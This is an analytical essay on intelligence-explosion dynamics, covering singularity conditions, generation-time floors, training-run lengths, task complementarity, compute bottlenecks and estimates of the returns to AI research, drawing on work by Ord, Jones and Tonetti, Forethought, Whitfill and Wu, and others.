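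The roboticist Hans Moravec examined whether a singularity would still occur with less than exponential progress. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, and tried different rules for how that power depends on knowledge. If power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. Moravec had also expected no singularity if power rises with the square of knowledge, for example because each computer gets faster and the number of computers grows too, but the model produces one in that case.

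The same contrast appears when progress is counted in design rounds. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. A thousand rounds take 15 years and a million take 29, and the total time grows without limit as rounds are added. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, infinitely many rounds finish within 3.3 years.

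Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, located the boundary between singular and non-singular growth more exactly. It lies just above a law much like A log A, where squaring the logarithmic factor produces a singularity. Ord finds the same narrow boundary in how quickly generation times must shrink. But the gap between exponential and singular growth, though narrow for continuous laws, is wide when growth happens in discrete rounds, because any process whose generation time stops falling is non-singular, even if its growth rate keeps rising.

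### A floor under the generation time

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He doesn't propose a figure for the minimum, so the table uses one week and three months as illustrations. Each round doubles A, and the rounds follow the 2-year, 1-year, half-year schedule until they reach the minimum.

| Year | No floor | One-week floor | Three-month floor |
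|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 256 | 32 |
| 4.5 | | 17 billion | 128 |
| 5 | | about 10^18 | 512 |

Growth settles at 52 doublings a year with the one-week floor and at 4 doublings, or 16-fold, a year with the three-month floor. Neither curve has a singularity. Compared with having no floor, the one-week floor delays a thousandfold gain by less than two weeks, while the three-month floor delays it by 15 months. How low the floor is therefore matters much more than whether the curve is formally singular.

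Growth depends on the gain per round as well as the minimum length of a round. If each three-month round multiplied A by 10 instead of 2, A would grow 10,000-fold a year. Steady exponential growth requires every round to multiply A by the same factor, but that factor keeps rising when the returns to research exceed 1.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, published in October 2026, works out what happens then. It takes the research law for full automation and adds a fixed deployment delay D, so that today's research labour depends on the technology level a time D ago:

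Ȧ(t) = c A(t)^(1−β) A(t − D)^λ

Difficulty still depends on the current level, as in Burtsev's model. Substituting B = A^β removes the current level from the right-hand side:

Ḃ(t) = βc B(t − D)^r

During the first period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on levels from before the start. These are finite, so B is finite at the end of the period. The same argument applies to each later period, so there is no singularity on any date, whatever the value of r, as long as the delay is above zero. If r is above 1, growth is still double-exponential, and the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r over each delay. With r = 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run.

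The delay also slows growth well before the singularity would have occurred. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and starting pace, A reaches infinity after 16.7 months if there is no delay, but a three-month delay limits its rise by then to only 50-fold. With the delay, the pace of progress takes about three years, instead of 15 months, to reach ten times its starting value. A has to rise about a hundred-million-fold to reach that pace, compared with 370-fold without the delay. Software on fixed hardware might easily run out of possible improvements first, so a three-month delay that never shrinks is a serious obstacle to the tenfold speed-up as well as to the singularity.

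However, the proof applies only if all the feedback is delayed and the delay doesn't get shorter. An explosion could still occur if the system also had an instantaneous route to improvement that was strong enough to sustain itself, or if the time needed to train and deploy each model were cut many times.

### Four phases

Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to pass through several phases.

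At first, people do nearly all the research and A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls towards machine speeds, so the growth rate rises and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time reaches its floor, the growth rate stops rising and A grows exponentially again, but much faster. Finally, A approaches some limit and levels off, so the machine-paced exponential is the lower part of an S-curve.

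For example, suppose each round doubles A, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Without a floor, there would be a singularity after ten years. With a floor of one month, the acceleration lasts for 24 rounds, or a little over nine years, and growth speeds up from one doubling a year to twelve. A model of super-exponential growth would fit this whole period very well and then fail within months.

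The machine-paced exponential depends on Ord's assumption, which he calls "quite plausible", that each round multiplies A by the same factor. In the equation with a fixed delay, this corresponds to r = 1. If r stayed above 1 once the generation time reached its floor, growth would keep accelerating, and if r had already fallen below 1, A would never settle into an exponential. If each round added a fixed amount, A would rise in a straight line. The phases are one possible sequence, in which the generation time stops falling before software gets near its limits.

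### How long a round takes now

AI research contains many loops of different lengths. According to Ord, designing a successor to the current method of printing chips takes decades, designing better pretraining takes months, and redesigning an agent's scaffold can take seconds. *Pretraining* is the long phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Post-training* then develops particular skills and behaviour. A *scaffold* is the software around a finished model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory.

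The best figures are for pretraining. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the training time of a leading model at about three months. Epoch AI found that training time had grown by about 40 per cent a year across 38 leading language models released since 2020. A singularity would require training times to shrink instead, though companies have lengthened their runs by choice, to get more capable models.

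Developing a generation of models takes longer than its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe that run as the last step, after running experiments at various scales, producing synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement of the model. A company can use the model for its own research during that time, so the generation time is longer than the final run but shorter than the full cycle from idea to release.

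The interval between releases can be shorter than the generation time, because a company can work on several models at once or release an old base model with new post-training. *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?* (2026) lists three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released in February, April and May 2026, but those dates don't show how long each generation took. Forethought reported in 2025 that post-training was far shorter than pretraining but was becoming longer and more important, which suggests that part of the loop now runs through post-training and is faster as a result. Few public figures exist for how long post-training takes. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that now makes up much of post-training.

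Scaffolds have by far the shortest improvement loop, and an agent can rewrite its own scaffold. If this loop could sustain itself, the months needed for training would hardly matter. Ord thinks it would quickly run out of improvements, because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) similarly concludes that, with a model's weights fixed, gains from better scaffolds and repeated attempts level off at a ceiling, and that raising this ceiling has required more training. The scaffold loop therefore seems too weak to take off alone, although it could still add a burst of improvement to every generation of models.

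### Shortening the training runs

A company could use part of each gain in training efficiency to shorten runs instead of making models more capable. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in efficiency, which could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for capability. If every run is somewhat shorter than the last, run lengths could approach zero, as Ord's theorem requires.

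The need to retrain slows progress less than one might expect. Forethought roughly estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, training must also take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but about 20 per cent more slowly. The slowdown is larger when the acceleration would have been fast. If software needed to double only once to double the pace of research, retraining would raise that to two doublings. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, the number of doublings rises from 2.6 to 3.6.

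These figures assume that training runs get shorter gradually as automation advances. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while runs are still long. In this scenario, algorithms double in efficiency about once a month at first, and the table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
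|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

According to Forethought, if training runs initially take about three months, an explosion in under ten months requires very extreme assumptions, unless improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. This model still reaches infinity only because it assumes that training is continuous and that each day of training immediately makes the AI a little better. Setting a minimum length for each round of training would remove the infinity, and might also mean that the delays in the table are too short.

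Faster progress would give companies a commercial reason to shorten their training runs, so runs should get shorter without anyone making that a goal. Suppose a company wants the best model by a fixed date, and the technology available at the start of a run improves at a rate g. A run of length L gets L months of computing but uses technology that is L months old by the end. The useful computation is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. This is the rule in Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, as Epoch AI later estimated, the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithmic progress became ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about one month.

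None of these arguments shows that run lengths can keep falling. Halving the computation for a run halves its duration only if the company can still spread the work over as many chips, and Forethought admits that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, points out that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking each new system may take more resources. Some tests also have to last as long as the behaviour they measure, so testing whether an AI can work for a month without supervision would take a month.

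### Fast enough without a singularity

Almost nobody expects a literal infinity, so the practical use of Ord's theorem is to draw attention to the generation time, which companies can measure. The theorem gives little reason to think growth would be slow, and Ord warns against reading it that way. If AI made human-only progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord thinks this alone would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, because safety research and public debate might not speed up to match.

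Growth that accelerates without a singularity can be faster still. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent, and so on. It roughly follows the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date but rises about 1,300-fold in the first year and about 3 trillion-fold by the end of the second.

Solomonoff listed developments of the previous hundred years, from relativity and the motor car to nuclear weapons and digital computers, and asked what would happen if they all arrived in a single year. He thought people had already used nuclear energy badly, even though they had decades to consider it.

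Companies' current procedures for checking their models give a rough idea of how fast institutions can respond. According to *Audit the Scaffold*, Anthropic reassesses the dangers of its models after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. If effective computing power doubled every three months, it would rise fourfold in six months, so both triggers would come at about the same time. If it doubled every week, the company would have to start a new assessment every two weeks. Improvements to scaffolds, which have the shortest generation time, may not prompt an assessment at all, since both triggers depend on training.

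## The view that bottlenecks and limits would cut a surge short

Long training runs slow the feedback loop, and a missing input can stop it. AI research needs researchers (human or artificial), chips to run experiments on, and data to train with. If AI multiplies the researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed, many of the new researchers may have nothing useful to do. Even with plenty of all three, software must eventually run out of room to improve.

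### Complementary tasks

Suppose a research project takes ten days, nine for writing code and one for deciding what to test. If AI makes the coding a hundred times faster, the project takes just under 1.1 days. Even if coding were instant, deciding what to test would still take a day, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point about computers that invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

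Tasks like these are *complements*: each is necessary, so the slowest limits the pace of the whole. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's model). If one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ per cent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. Between 0 and 1, adding more of one input with the other held fixed raises output, but only up to a ceiling. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

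The ceiling is easiest to see at σ = ½. If r is the amount of work that goes into each task and R is total research output, then 1/R is the average of 1/r over all the tasks. If r becomes infinite for one task, its 1/r falls to zero, but the other tasks keep the average above zero, so R stays finite.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out the ceiling for whole economies. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

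(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so at σ = ½, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, output would rise by less than 20 per cent.

This formula assumes that no one changes tasks when AI takes over some of the work. In a laboratory, people whose work AI takes over can move to the tasks it can't do, which raises the exponent from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). The table shows the most research a laboratory could then produce with unlimited AI labour, as a multiple of what its people would produce without AI.

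| Share of research tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 130,000 |

People who agree that AI will soon do 90 per cent of AI research could therefore still disagree about how much the remaining 10 per cent matters. That remainder caps the speed-up at 27-fold if σ = 0.3 and at 370-fold if σ = 0.61.

### Dampening, and how automation could offset it

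Each additional AI worker contributes less than the last long before a laboratory reaches its ceiling. Suppose σ is ½ and AI can do half of the tasks.

| AI workers per human researcher | Research output (people alone = 1) | Effect of 1% more AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | +0.5% |
| 9 | 3.6 | +0.1% |
| 99 | 3.96 | +0.01% |

Davidson and colleagues call this *endogenous dampening*. A large AI workforce weakens the link through which AI speeds up research, so a feedback loop that amplifies itself at first may stop doing so.

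Jones and Tonetti find something similar in economic history. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did, but those gains would soon have added little to overall productivity. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

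Jones and Tonetti then project the process forward, with automation and research each speeding up the other. If machines go on improving at the pace typical of private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060. In either case, if some tasks always require people, growth stays finite and eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year.

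The acceleration is so slow because the remaining human tasks hold growth back and because growth starts at only a few per cent a year. Diminishing returns to research don't explain it. With the numbers Jones and Tonetti use, each doubling of cumulative research produces about 1.4 doublings of machine productivity in the business version and 3.3 in the computer version. This ratio, the returns to research r, is above 1 in both.

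However, the model is a poor guide to what might happen inside an AI company. It uses a single automation process for research and everything else, so machines can't take over AI research sooner than they take over the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building as work that people will probably keep for decades, but an AI laboratory needs neither. Their historical estimates are also uncertain, because they estimated how many tasks machines took over each year by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic measurement".

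Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation can offset dampening, because AI can do more tasks as its workforce grows. Suppose that, in the table, the number of AI workers per person rises from 9 to 99 while the share of tasks AI can do rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Research output then rises from 3.6 to 55. Output has grown 15-fold and the AI workforce 11-fold, so the loop has become stronger.

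How fast the share of tasks that only people can do has to fall depends on σ. It has to halve every time the AI workforce quadruples if σ = ½, and every time the workforce doubles if σ = 0.

There is little evidence on the actual pace of automation. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The rest of the work shrank from 99 to 74 per cent, which at σ = ½ raises the ceiling on research 1.8-fold. Automating another 25 percentage points would raise it a further 2.3-fold, because each task matters more when fewer are left. But companies presumably automate the easy tasks first, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will slow the others.

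### Why AI must get both better and cheaper

Karthik Tadepalli gave an exact condition for "fast enough" in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). He starts from a weakness in the research law, which counts researchers by the amount of work they do and ignores the kind. He finds it implausible that, as the law implies, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

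His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Both depend on the technology level A:

- The share of tasks that only people can do is A^(−μ).
- The work done per unit of computing power is proportional to A^η.

The exponents μ (mu, unrelated to the fold here) and η (eta) measure how quickly better technology leads to each kind of progress. If μ is ½, quadrupling A halves the human-only share. The number of people and computing power stay fixed, and σ is below 1.

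Research output R then has two ceilings. It can't exceed the combined workforce of people and AI, which in the long run grows as A^η. Nor can it exceed the limit set by the human-only tasks, which is the ceiling in the first table and grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run R follows whichever ceiling rises more slowly. By the research law, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ/A^β, so it keeps rising only if both of these hold:

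- λη > β
- λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition is about efficiency and the second about capability. The long-run results below use λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and σ = ½.

| η | μ | Effect of each doubling of A on its growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | rises 15% |
| 1 | 0.25 | falls 7% |
| 10 | 0.25 | falls 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | falls 7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | falls 7% |

In the second row, AI learns new tasks too slowly. In the third row, η is ten times as large, but this doesn't help in the long run because the AI gets cheaper only at tasks that are no longer bottlenecks. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that activities where productivity barely improves take up a growing share of costs.

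The last two rows show that faster gains in capability can't make up for slow gains in efficiency. A newly automated task still needs computing power, and if the supply is fixed, that power has to come from other tasks. Suppose the AI workforce is three times as large as the human one. A laboratory gets the most output by spreading all its workers, human and AI, evenly over all the tasks, which gives four times the output of its people alone. It can do this once AI is able to do 75 per cent of the tasks. If AI learns the other 25 per cent as well, output stays the same until efficiency improves and the workforce grows.

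An explosion in this model doesn't require full automation, since the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If that share stopped shrinking, a sustained explosion would be impossible, but the surge could still be very large before it stalled. If 1 per cent of tasks stayed human forever and σ were ½, the ceiling on research would be 10,000 times what people could produce alone.

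In the model, an AI that becomes much better than any person at choosing research directions counts only as more efficient at that task. Tadepalli concedes that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. By his estimates, efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short. The model also omits the computing power that experiments use, which may be the tightest bottleneck.

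### Growth spurts

Even if AI does all of the research on some part of a system, the whole system may not improve much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an AI system made of two algorithms that both have to run. Efficiency is the inverse of the computing power required, and the computing costs of the two parts add up, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Let A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, so the total cost is 2 and A is 0.5. Suppose AI improves A₂ a hundredfold but cannot improve A₁. The total cost falls to 1.01 and A rises to 0.99, so the efficiency of the whole slightly less than doubles. A 1 per cent improvement in A₂ raised A by 0.5 per cent at the start, but now raises it by 0.01 per cent.

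The result can be a growth spurt. For example, suppose the part that AI can improve starts out using 10 of every 11 units of computing power, and its percentage growth rate is proportional to A^1.5/A₂^0.5, so that better AI speeds up the research while growing difficulty slows it down. Overall progress accelerates until A has risen 4.4-fold, when the pace is 2.4 times its starting value. Progress then slows, and by the time A₂ has improved a hundredfold, A has risen tenfold and the pace is less than a third of its starting value. Someone who measured the loop while progress was accelerating would correctly find that it was amplifying itself, but should not expect this to continue.

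A spurt can also end because one component nears a natural limit. The usual example is a *kernel*, a small program that tells a chip how to carry out a calculation. If a kernel already reaches half of the chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

Designing new model architectures may be the part that lags, because testing one properly requires expensive training. A spurt could still last longer if AI began to improve that part. Companies would have a strong incentive to achieve this, because as one part becomes easy, nearly all the remaining gains come from improving the other.

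### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. If chips limit how many experiments a laboratory can run, adding millions of automated researchers but no chips might not help it learn much faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software explosion.

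Whether the objection succeeds depends on how well thinking can replace computing. More careful researchers could design better experiments, choose the most promising ones and test ideas at a small scale first. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their model, σ is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the computing power for research. If σ is above 1, computing power doesn't stop the loop, and an explosion requires the familiar condition that λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, computing power caps total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. But human researchers could then produce an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

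They inferred σ from what companies buy. A laboratory that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more of whichever input has become cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other:

ln(computing power per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing power) + constant

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of computing power from cloud companies' chip rental prices. Over the period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories used far more of it per researcher. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that halving the relative price of computing power increased its use per researcher sixfold. By this measure, computing power and researchers are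 good substitutes.

Frontier models also grew enormously over those years, and a researcher who wants to know what works in a large model may need to run large experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because the models grew faster than the price of computing power fell. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When σ is zero, researchers and large experiments must be combined in fixed proportions.

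If σ is close to zero, millions of AI researchers would add almost nothing unless a laboratory also got more chips. At intermediate values, a large one-off acceleration is possible despite a compute bottleneck. Suppose researchers and experiments each account for half of research costs, and AI makes researchers unlimited while computing power stays fixed. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, research effort could at most double if σ = ½, but could rise up to 16-fold if σ = 0.8.

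Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much for research as for training, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs used only 10 per cent of the computing power for research and development, and experiments used the other 90 per cent. The estimate of 2.58 for σ also depends on the measure of chip prices. When Whitfill and Wu used an alternative measure, σ fell to 0.89, which is low enough for computing power to block an explosion.

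The second estimate is also hard to reconcile with the growth in laboratories' staff. If research computing power is always a third of training computing power, the number of frontier-scale experiments that a laboratory can run never changes. With σ at zero, the number of researchers shouldn't change either, because the laboratory needs the two in a fixed ratio. But the staffs of OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. One possible explanation is that researchers got better at learning from small experiments, so the same chips could support more researchers.

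The disagreement is probably mainly about whether small experiments can predict results at full scale. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale does so reliably, a laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-scale run. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't affect whether an explosion is possible. The advantage would matter if it kept growing because AI found ways to learn from ever smaller experiments, since a fixed stock of chips would then yield more and more useful results. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about much larger models. They call for more data to settle the question.

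Training data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, by 2028 the supply of text on the internet will be growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress. Recent gains in mathematics and programming have relied instead on problems where a model can make its own attempts and a computer can check them. AI research has many problems like that, since an agent can test whether a change to a training program helps. Biology has fewer, because feedback often comes from slow and expensive experiments on living things. A data shortage might therefore slow progress in biology while AI research continued to accelerate.

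### How much room software has left

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against sustained acceleration in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim that growth will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, that any essential process that doesn't speed up becomes a bottleneck, and that hardware will run into physical limits. Genewein and colleagues cite him in support of their own doubts about hyperbolic growth.

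Thorstad adds that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential growth in computing power, for example, has produced roughly steady gains in chess programs' ratings. If ability is proportional to the logarithm of A, ordinary exponential growth in A adds the same amount of ability every year.

This objection is weaker against growth that is faster than exponential. The logarithm of A rises at the percentage growth rate of A, which increases in an explosion. If that rate goes up tenfold, ability improves ten times as fast, even when measured on a logarithmic scale. The objection is stronger if the research that AI does depends on its ability in this sense, because research labour would then rise only with the logarithm of A and would soon fall behind the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Proponents of an explosion can reply that more efficient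 software also lets a company run more copies, and the number of copies rises in proportion to efficiency.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate the size of a surge. They guessed that full automation would immediately speed up software progress about eightfold, with a range of 2 to 32, and that r would then be about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the effective limits of software between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated system. From these guesses, they estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

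Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that better software, better chips and higher spending together now multiply effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress amount to three orders of magnitude and ten years to ten. Even the lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range would allow a surge equal to three years of progress. A surge equal to ten years would require software to improve much more and returns to stay high for long enough.

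Even if the limit is distant, acceleration could stop long before software stops improving, as it does with Burtsev's hardening frontier, because it stops when r falls below 1. Chan and colleagues' figures, with r at 1.39 and λ at 1.40, can serve as an example. If the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, and r falls by the same amount with every tenfold gain until it reaches zero there, then r drops below 1 after a gain of only about 600-fold, less than a third of the way to the limit on a logarithmic scale. By that point the pace of progress has risen about fourfold. For it to rise tenfold, the limit would have to be more than 16 orders of magnitude away, just beyond the far end of Davidson and Houlden's range.

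In this example, automating the research would speed up progress more than the feedback loop that follows. Progress would become eight times as fast when AI takes over the research, then accelerate another fourfold, making it 32 times as fast as before. Someone could agree with Thorstad that growth can't keep accelerating for long and still expect a few years of progress to happen within months.

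*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, considers slower feedback loops through chips alongside the software loop. The chip loops could continue after the software loop had stalled, because the limits of software don't apply to them. They would also supply the computing power for experiments that a software-only surge might lack.

### Institutions that don't speed up

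The obstacles described so far would limit what AI can do, but Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more concerned with how quickly people can use it. In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative, that its abilities will keep improving quickly, and that it may automate AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that gets access to a better model still has to decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator.

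They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, open-ended judgement would be the slow component in the growth-spurt model, and better coding agents would speed up AI research less and less. If AI closes the gap, this limit on research disappears, but the hospital would still be constrained by its regulator.

This view is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory. Jones and Tonetti's model similarly combines very high productivity in some tasks with modest growth in the economy overall. A society in that position would have more time before AI changed most people's jobs, but not necessarily before AI became dangerous.

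Jones warns that the same weak links that delay the benefits of AI may bring its risks forward, because damage to one link can break the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering can't transform the economy while people still do the other tasks, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory without waiting for any institution to adapt.

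## Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

People who expect an explosion and people who expect a fizzle can use the same equations and disagree only about the numbers that go into them. The two most important numbers are the returns to research, r, and the loop gain. The value of r determines whether progress would accelerate once AI did all of the research. The loop gain determines whether AI's contribution is already enough to make progress accelerate while people still do much of the work. The loop gain can be well below 1 today even if r is above 1, because better AI so far only partly replaces researchers.

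### Reading r off two growth rates

There is a shortcut for estimating r. As long as the technology level A and research effort L both grow at steady percentage rates, the research law gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

If software efficiency doubles every year while research effort also doubles every year, r is 1. If effort instead doubles every two years, r is 2. We can calculate r from these two growth rates without measuring λ and β separately.

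Chan and colleagues take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI. Their central estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for the third subfield is 0.38 to 2.71, so only the language-model estimate excludes a fizzle, and it does so narrowly. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess and got 0.83, which suggests a fizzle, but the error they reported implies a 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 1.12.

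These estimates depend on rough measures of research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. If the count leaves out neighbouring fields that also contributed, and those fields grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be wrong in a direction that is hard to guess. Most estimates also ignore progress outside pretraining, such as better post-training and better tools for agents, which would make the true r higher than estimated.

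The most important bias probably makes the published figures too high. Training runs grew enormously over the years the figures cover, and some methods work better in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parts for each word. In his invented numbers, the design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. Someone measuring at the larger scale would credit researchers with a fourfold improvement, although most of it came from having more chips. In a software explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so researchers would get only the smaller gain.

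Davidson thinks the bias is small if companies compare each model with one from a few months or a year before. Suppose a company's new model takes 3 × 10^25 operations, and last year's algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it. The apparent gain is 3.3-fold. At last year's scale of 10^25 operations, the new algorithms might reduce the operations needed by a factor of only 2.5. The growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, would then be about a quarter lower than it seemed. That would matter little for an estimate of 3, but it would reduce the computer-vision estimate from 1.26 to just under 1. Estimates that pool public models from many years could be more biased.

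In an extreme case, capability would stop rising once training compute stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors describe such a model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but also offer a less discouraging explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have looked for methods that work well in large runs because they knew larger runs were coming. If the stock of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for other methods.

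### When research effort takes off

The shortcut for r also requires steady growth, which AI research no longer has. Suppose that λ and β both equal 1, so that r is 1, and that research effort and the technology level have both tripled every year. Then a company starts using AI agents heavily, and its research effort begins to grow 27-fold a year. At first the technology level is still only tripling every year, so the ratio of the two growth rates drops to a third. It rises to 0.72 after half a year and 0.93 after a year. An analyst who used the shortcut in those months would conclude that returns had fallen sharply, although r was still 1.

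Counting only people causes the opposite error. The figure for effort then omits the research that agents do, so the estimate of r is too high.

To avoid this, Cunningham and his co-authors measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth in human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers, weighted by each input's share of spending. They assume that staff and experimental computing power triple every year, and that algorithmic efficiency does too, which gives an r of 1. They leave out AI researchers because nobody outside the companies knows what share of spending goes to them.

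That share has been changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents accounted for 5 per cent of research spending on average over that period, growth at this pace would raise the growth rate of total effort by about a third. With efficiency still tripling every year, the shortcut would then give 0.73 instead of 1. But the shortcut fails in this situation, so the lower figure wouldn't be trustworthy either.

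### How fast software improves

The numerator is also uncertain, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ enough to put r almost anywhere in the disputed range. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this improvement on small models. They took a public model recipe and a public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under 1.9-fold a year.

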